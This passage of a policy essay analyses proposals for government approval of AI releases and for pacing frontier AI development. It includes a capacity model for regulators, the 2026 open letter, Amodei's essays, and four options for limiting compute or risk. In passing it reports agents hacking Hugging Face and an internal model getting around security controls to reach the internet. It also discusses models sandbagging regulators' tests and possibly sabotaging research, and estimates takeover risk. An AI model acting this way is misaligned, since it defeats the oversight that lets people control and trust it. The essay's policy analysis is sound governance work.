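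If the law does not let the model ship, the same shortage creates a queue. After a year, the unfinished work amounts to 32 team-weeks, which four teams need eight weeks to clear, so a new model waits about eight weeks for testing to start. After two years it waits 16 weeks. By then the developer might have a better model ready and no longer want to sell the one being tested.

Either way, the regulator will be tempted to shorten its tests. It could clear the backlog by cutting each test from six team-weeks to 5.2, and nobody outside would notice until something went wrong. American drug regulation offers some evidence that deadlines have this effect. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data.

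A mixed rule would waste less time. The regulator would give every model a quick screening, which might take half a team-week. Models that looked harmless could ship when the deadline passed, and the rest would have to wait for a full test. Forty screenings would use 20 team-weeks and leave 188, enough for 31 full tests, so the four teams could manage as long as the screening cleared at least nine models a year. The rule would fail if the screening missed a dangerous ability, so the regulator should also fully test a few of the cleared models.

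More funding would also help, since a fifth team would remove the shortage in the basic example. Developers could pay for that team through fees, as drug companies have done for FDA reviewers since 1992. But experts are scarce, and Congress could easily grant the power to block releases years before CAISI had enough staff to use it well.

### Favouritism, incumbents and China

Critics of release approval worry most about what a president could do with it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the government can hold up a company's revenue, "an administration can extract concessions". An official might first ask a company for better security and later ask it to change how its model answers political questions.

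The events of June make this fear reasonable, but they also weaken it as an argument against legislation, because the government can already take a model off the market with fewer constraints than any of the three bills would impose. A good statute could limit the grounds for a ban, require officials to give written reasons and treat similar models alike, and provide an appeal within days. It could not make officials honest, and all three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which withdrew Fable 5. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the final decision to a commission with members from both parties, as it did for nuclear power, although a commission might be too slow for emergencies.

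Requiring approval before release could also protect today's leading developers from competition. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could become "a competitive moat". Khan similarly calls the tests that OpenAI's blueprint would require a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier.

Small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's thresholds, for example, would leave out most start-ups. But the exemption would not help a new company that is trying to catch up, and the delay might hurt that company more than the fee. An established developer can sell its old model while it waits, whereas a start-up that has no other product and spends $20 million a month would lose about $37 million in an eight-week queue. Testing each company's first frontier model before other models in the queue would remove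 much of this disadvantage with little downside.

RANE's analysis raises the possibility that American restrictions will help Chinese developers catch up and sell more abroad. They would probably do little to narrow the technical gap. The British institute estimates that downloadable models such as China's Kimi K3 trail by four to seven months in hacking. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead if all work stopped, but a review delays only the release, and the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. Amodei calls export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a major contributor to the American lead, and a review would leave those controls in place.

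The commercial risk is more serious. A foreign company that suddenly lost access to Fable 5 had a good reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not cut off. A short review before release would do less damage than a ban afterwards, because customers would not yet depend on the model, but a review with no deadline could still drive them away. Requiring American approval also could not stop foreigners from using a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the danger from such models would remain.

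### Models that nobody releases

A rule about releases does not apply to a model that its developer keeps internal, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Strict approval requirements could make this problem worse by encouraging companies to use their strongest models internally for longer before releasing them.

Models could also be checked before internal use. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for this, and SAFE would require testing before internal deployment. In September, Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal institute LawAI asked for compulsory incident reports, "greater visibility into internal deployments" and clear government powers to respond.

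Testing internal models would take far more people. If each of the 40 releases had two earlier internal versions that also needed a full test, the work would rise to 720 team-weeks, or 14 teams. Engineers also change internal models constantly, and a six-week wait before each experiment would stop ordinary research, including safety research. The government would therefore have to choose the most important moments to test, such as when a developer first gives a new model internet access or lets it run for days without supervision. An evaluator inside the company could see those moments coming, but a regulator who waits for a release application would learn about them too late.

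## Slowing development itself: proposals to pace frontier AI

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted governments to be able to slow the development of AI as well as its release, since a developer waiting for permission to release one model can still train the next. Pacing the frontier means deliberately limiting how soon developers build AI above a given capability level. It is one possible answer to the similarly named "pacing problem".

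### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They argued that companies may soon automate this research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or name a capability level at which anyone should. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

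SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the open letter at its launch, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. By a rough count cited in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was conspicuously missing. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

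OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes competition between the companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing even though all would be safer if they slowed down together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

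Some people thought the letter was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse. He argued that officials would close such a bridge, and that nobody would begin the discussion by praising how it could improve commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger is. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that AI researchers want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree on when to use it.

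### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

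His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

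Within nine hours, the leaders of three competing developers had backed Dario Amodei, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports objections from other executives. Mark Zuckerberg said that each company already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

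In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still opposed a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

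Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period. It also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, which also gave it time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

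The 14-day wait came 125 days after the letter and is much weaker than the rule Amodei wants for everyone. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. A 14-day wait would make its researchers use the previous model about 16% of the time, while a 90-day wait would keep them one model behind all the time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, the 14-day waits would delay that AI by at most 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should delay whether or not its rivals do.

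Amodei answers that a six-week delay is already substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also describes the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The difference between 14 days and 90 days may be the best measure so far of how much a willing company will slow down on its own.

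On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a rule would slow a developer only when its safeguards weren't yet adequate, whereas a waiting period applies to every step.

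### Rules on computing power

The most detailed set of options is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It describes four options, roughly in order of difficulty. The group assumes that the US government would enforce the rules, but thinks agreements between companies or state laws might be enough for some of the options.

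The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it used its chips. A training run would be hard to hide from them, but a company could stockpile data for training after the pause, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation.

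A second option would let research continue on a smaller scale. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, whose results they would have to publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, or 50,000 chips at a company with a million. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing power would, which brings the effective total to 10%, or 100,000 chips.

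If the company had been using half its chips for capability research, this would cut the computing power for that research by four fifths. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. The effect would also shrink over time. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 10% of it would equal the amount originally used for capability research after about 2.3 years. A regulator would therefore have to raise the minimum shares regularly to keep the same effect.

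Auditors would check both shares, and interviews with employees might be enough if penalties were harsh. A company could still evade the customer share by having a friendly "customer" use its models to generate training data and sell it back. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

The safety share is harder to police, because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable. The publication requirement is meant to deter companies from using the share to look for better training methods, since they would pay for the whole experiment and then have to give the result to their competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their company's best models if they had to publish the code. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions for trade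 secrets, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

The government would also test internal models to see whether the limits were slowing progress, and would tighten the limits if they weren't. Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having other AI systems review the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

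### Old models for new research

The third option, a longer version of Amodei's waiting period, would bar companies from using an AI model in their research until nine months after it finished training. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, its researchers would have to work with a model about three generations old. The AI Futures Project recommends either this rule or the computing shares.

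This rule has the greatest effect when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest one can. If it doubles once a year, the older model can handle tasks about 60% as long. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could therefore accept the rule, since they expect it to change little. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. And companies would have a reason to release a new model to the public before using it in their own research, which would reverse the usual order and let outsiders see it sooner.

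The age of a model is easy to state, but auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer could ask the newest model to fix a customer's software and then use the same fix in the training system. Exceptions for testing and safety research would be useful, but companies could claim them for other work. A company might also keep retraining an old model and claim that the model had finished training long ago, so the rule would have to define "finished" precisely.

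The age rule and the computing shares are both indirect. A fixed share of computing power would gain most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. The age rule does this better because it slows the later stages more.

### One per cent a month

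The fourth option would limit the risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit. A company could develop AI as fast as it liked if it could show this was safe, but it would have to stop using any model it caught acting against its instructions.

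The AI Futures Project gives an example with a limit of 1% a month. If three companies each run exactly that risk for 18 months, there are 3 × 18 = 54 chances for something to go wrong. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

or about 42%. This closely matches the group's own assumptions. It supposes that AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating programming to surpassing top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the risk of a takeover would be 75%, which works out at about 2.5% a month for each company. Regulation could reduce the total to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

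But the 18-month estimate assumes development at full speed, and a rule that worked would presumably slow it down. If development took a year longer, the same limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6% a month.

| Risk for each company, per month | Total for three companies over 18 months | Total over 30 months |
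|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% |

The total also depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. If all three made the same mistakes at the same time, a 1% monthly risk would add up to only about 17% over 18 months. The group expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones, so a real limit would have to rise above 1% towards the end.

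The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the failure could cause human extinction. The group proposes the figure because it thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve if AI improves very quickly, and a stricter limit might let China move ahead.

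The main weakness of a risk cap is that the risk is hard to measure. METR's existing reviews of frontier developers do not quantify it, and nobody can check an estimate of 1% against past AI takeovers because there have been none. Companies would press assessors for lower figures, and an assessor who gave in could call the result an honest judgment. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to pay for safety research that will take years. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be the best of the four options but worries that a badly run one could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

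### A limit on growth in the SAFE AI Act

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to these ideas. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, the draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit depends on how much better each model is than earlier ones and how soon it arrives. Because release approval applies to one model at a time, a developer could win approval for every model it released and still exceed the limit.

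The Epoch Capabilities Index can illustrate the difference, although a regulator might choose a different measure. Suppose the regulator allowed a rise of at most seven points a year, half the recent rate. A developer whose next model was likely to score seven points above its last would have to take a year to make that gain instead of six months, even if both models were safe to release. If the limit covered internal models, the developer could not avoid it by not releasing the stronger model.

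Such a limit would help if the danger came from the speed of change, for example if new models found software flaws faster than security teams could fix them. It would work poorly against a single dangerous ability, since a model could learn to help make a biological weapon while its overall score barely moved. A regulator would therefore need both powers. The Act's 18-month wait is another difficulty. The AI Futures Project's researchers are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI fully automates programming, and their median forecasts for that point fall between 2027 and 2030.

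### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to pacing is that China would keep developing frontier AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued on the day Amodei's first essay came out that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Unlike release approval, pacing directly reduces the American lead.

A little arithmetic shows how much time is available. If the United States leads by L months and slows to a fraction f of its former speed while China continues at full speed, the lead runs out after

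L ÷ (1 − f)

months. With a lead of 12 months, American developers could stop for 12 months, work at half speed for 24, or work at three-quarters speed for 48. In each case they would reach a given level of capability 12 months later than they otherwise would have. Without China's cooperation, the time gained cannot exceed the lead, as Amodei acknowledges.

The AI Futures Project estimates America's lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. Some train their own models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test the one-year figure without slowing down. A year is also the low end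 of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain, so his plan probably needs an agreement with China to work.

Racing to build a very powerful model also gains a developer almost nothing if Chinese spies then steal a copy, so spending a few months on security could lengthen the effective lead. Amodei adds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as chip export controls. American companies could also return to full speed if China were about to overtake them.

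The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could gain years or even decades. But governments would have to detect cheating by other states, which can hide data centres and tamper with equipment. A long agreement could also leave large numbers of chips unused for AI research, and if it collapsed, both countries could start using them all at once. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having second thoughts like those in the United States. That month, however, the White House made a modest start by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

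### Abuse of power and the cost of delay

A government that can slow AI development can also use that power against a company it dislikes, as many people suspected had happened in the June withdrawal. The danger varies between the four options. Everyone can see whether a 70% rule applies to all companies, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be fairly easy to catch. A risk cap depends on judgment, so a hostile administration could pressure the assessors to fail one company and pass another. This is a good reason to start with the cruder rules. These can still be unfair, because a new developer without customers would have no use for 70% of its chips, while an established one might already use most of its chips to serve the public.

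Delay would also hurt people whom better AI could have helped. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Keeping 70% of computing power for customers would let people continue to benefit from existing models, but they would wait longer for the benefits of new ones. Delay would have a financial cost too, since Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

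The comparison depends on how much safer a delay makes the world. Suppose advanced AI would save five million lives a year, so that a one-year delay costs five million. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.06%

or about one in 1,600. Anyone who accepts even a small part of the AI Futures Project's estimates will think this an easy bargain. Someone who puts the danger at one in a million will not, because no delay could then reduce it by enough. But even a person who fears extinction should oppose a delay that only moves the same risk to the following year.

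### Who should set the speed

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to design the rules. He argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any that became inconvenient. He points out that embedded evaluators would be weaker than bank supervisors because no government requires companies to admit them, and that they might earn only a fifth of what the company's own engineers do. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce its rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

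Sacks was suspicious for nearly the opposite reason. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their essays were "just another bid for regulatory capture". By December both had slowed down to some extent. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security controls to reach the internet. The companies gave something up by delaying, which makes pure self-interest a less convincing explanation. But the delays also support Karpf's main point, because each company chose the length of its own delay and can end it at any time.

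Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting, as well as self-regulation, a federal law that lets states go further and holds companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Those terms are less favourable to the industry than Karpf's criticism, written after the first essay, suggests. The safest conclusion is that developers should supply evidence about what a limit would do, while people who do not profit from faster progress should choose the limit and decide when to lift it.

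### Preparing to slow down, and using the time

Governments could prepare for pacing without imposing it yet, which is all the signatories of the July letter requested. The AI Futures Project recommends trials of every option, beginning with a requirement to use 5% to 20% of computing power for published safety research. Officials could choose auditors in advance and negotiate what the auditors may see. Companies could disclose how they divide their computing power and whether they have trained their models to seem safer than they are. Engineers could develop software that proves what a chip has been running without revealing company secrets, and equipment that monitors connections between chips, which an agreement with China would need.

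The group's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now. Some think it would clearly help, while others expect it to have little effect or help only slightly. Waiting preserves more of the American lead for the most dangerous period. But people may not agree that this period has begun until it is well under way, and a government that has never tried to enforce a limit would then have to enforce one quickly.

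Pacing is also the only approach that slows the technology instead of speeding up or adapting the law. On the four-month doubling trend, task length would grow 512-fold in the 36 months it takes to pass a law. At half speed, it would grow about 23-fold, the same as if legislators had finished in 18 months. But a 12-month lead would be used up after 24 months at half speed. If developers then spent the last 12 months at full speed, task length would grow 64-fold in total.

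That gain would help institutions only if they used the time. Amodei mostly wants it for alignment research, which might make the next models safer but would not give a regulator more staff or powers. For the law to catch up, a government would have to spend the same months hiring and training testers, correcting faulty definitions of a reportable incident, giving inspectors a right of access, and deciding which test results should stop a training run. It would also need to negotiate with China while it still had a lead to bargain with. Legislators may find this hard during a slowdown, with fewer alarming new models to hold their attention. The law that imposes the limit could set deadlines for these tasks and keep the limit in place until they are done. But a government that disliked AI could then prolong the limit by failing to do its own work, so the law would also need a final end date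 for the limit.
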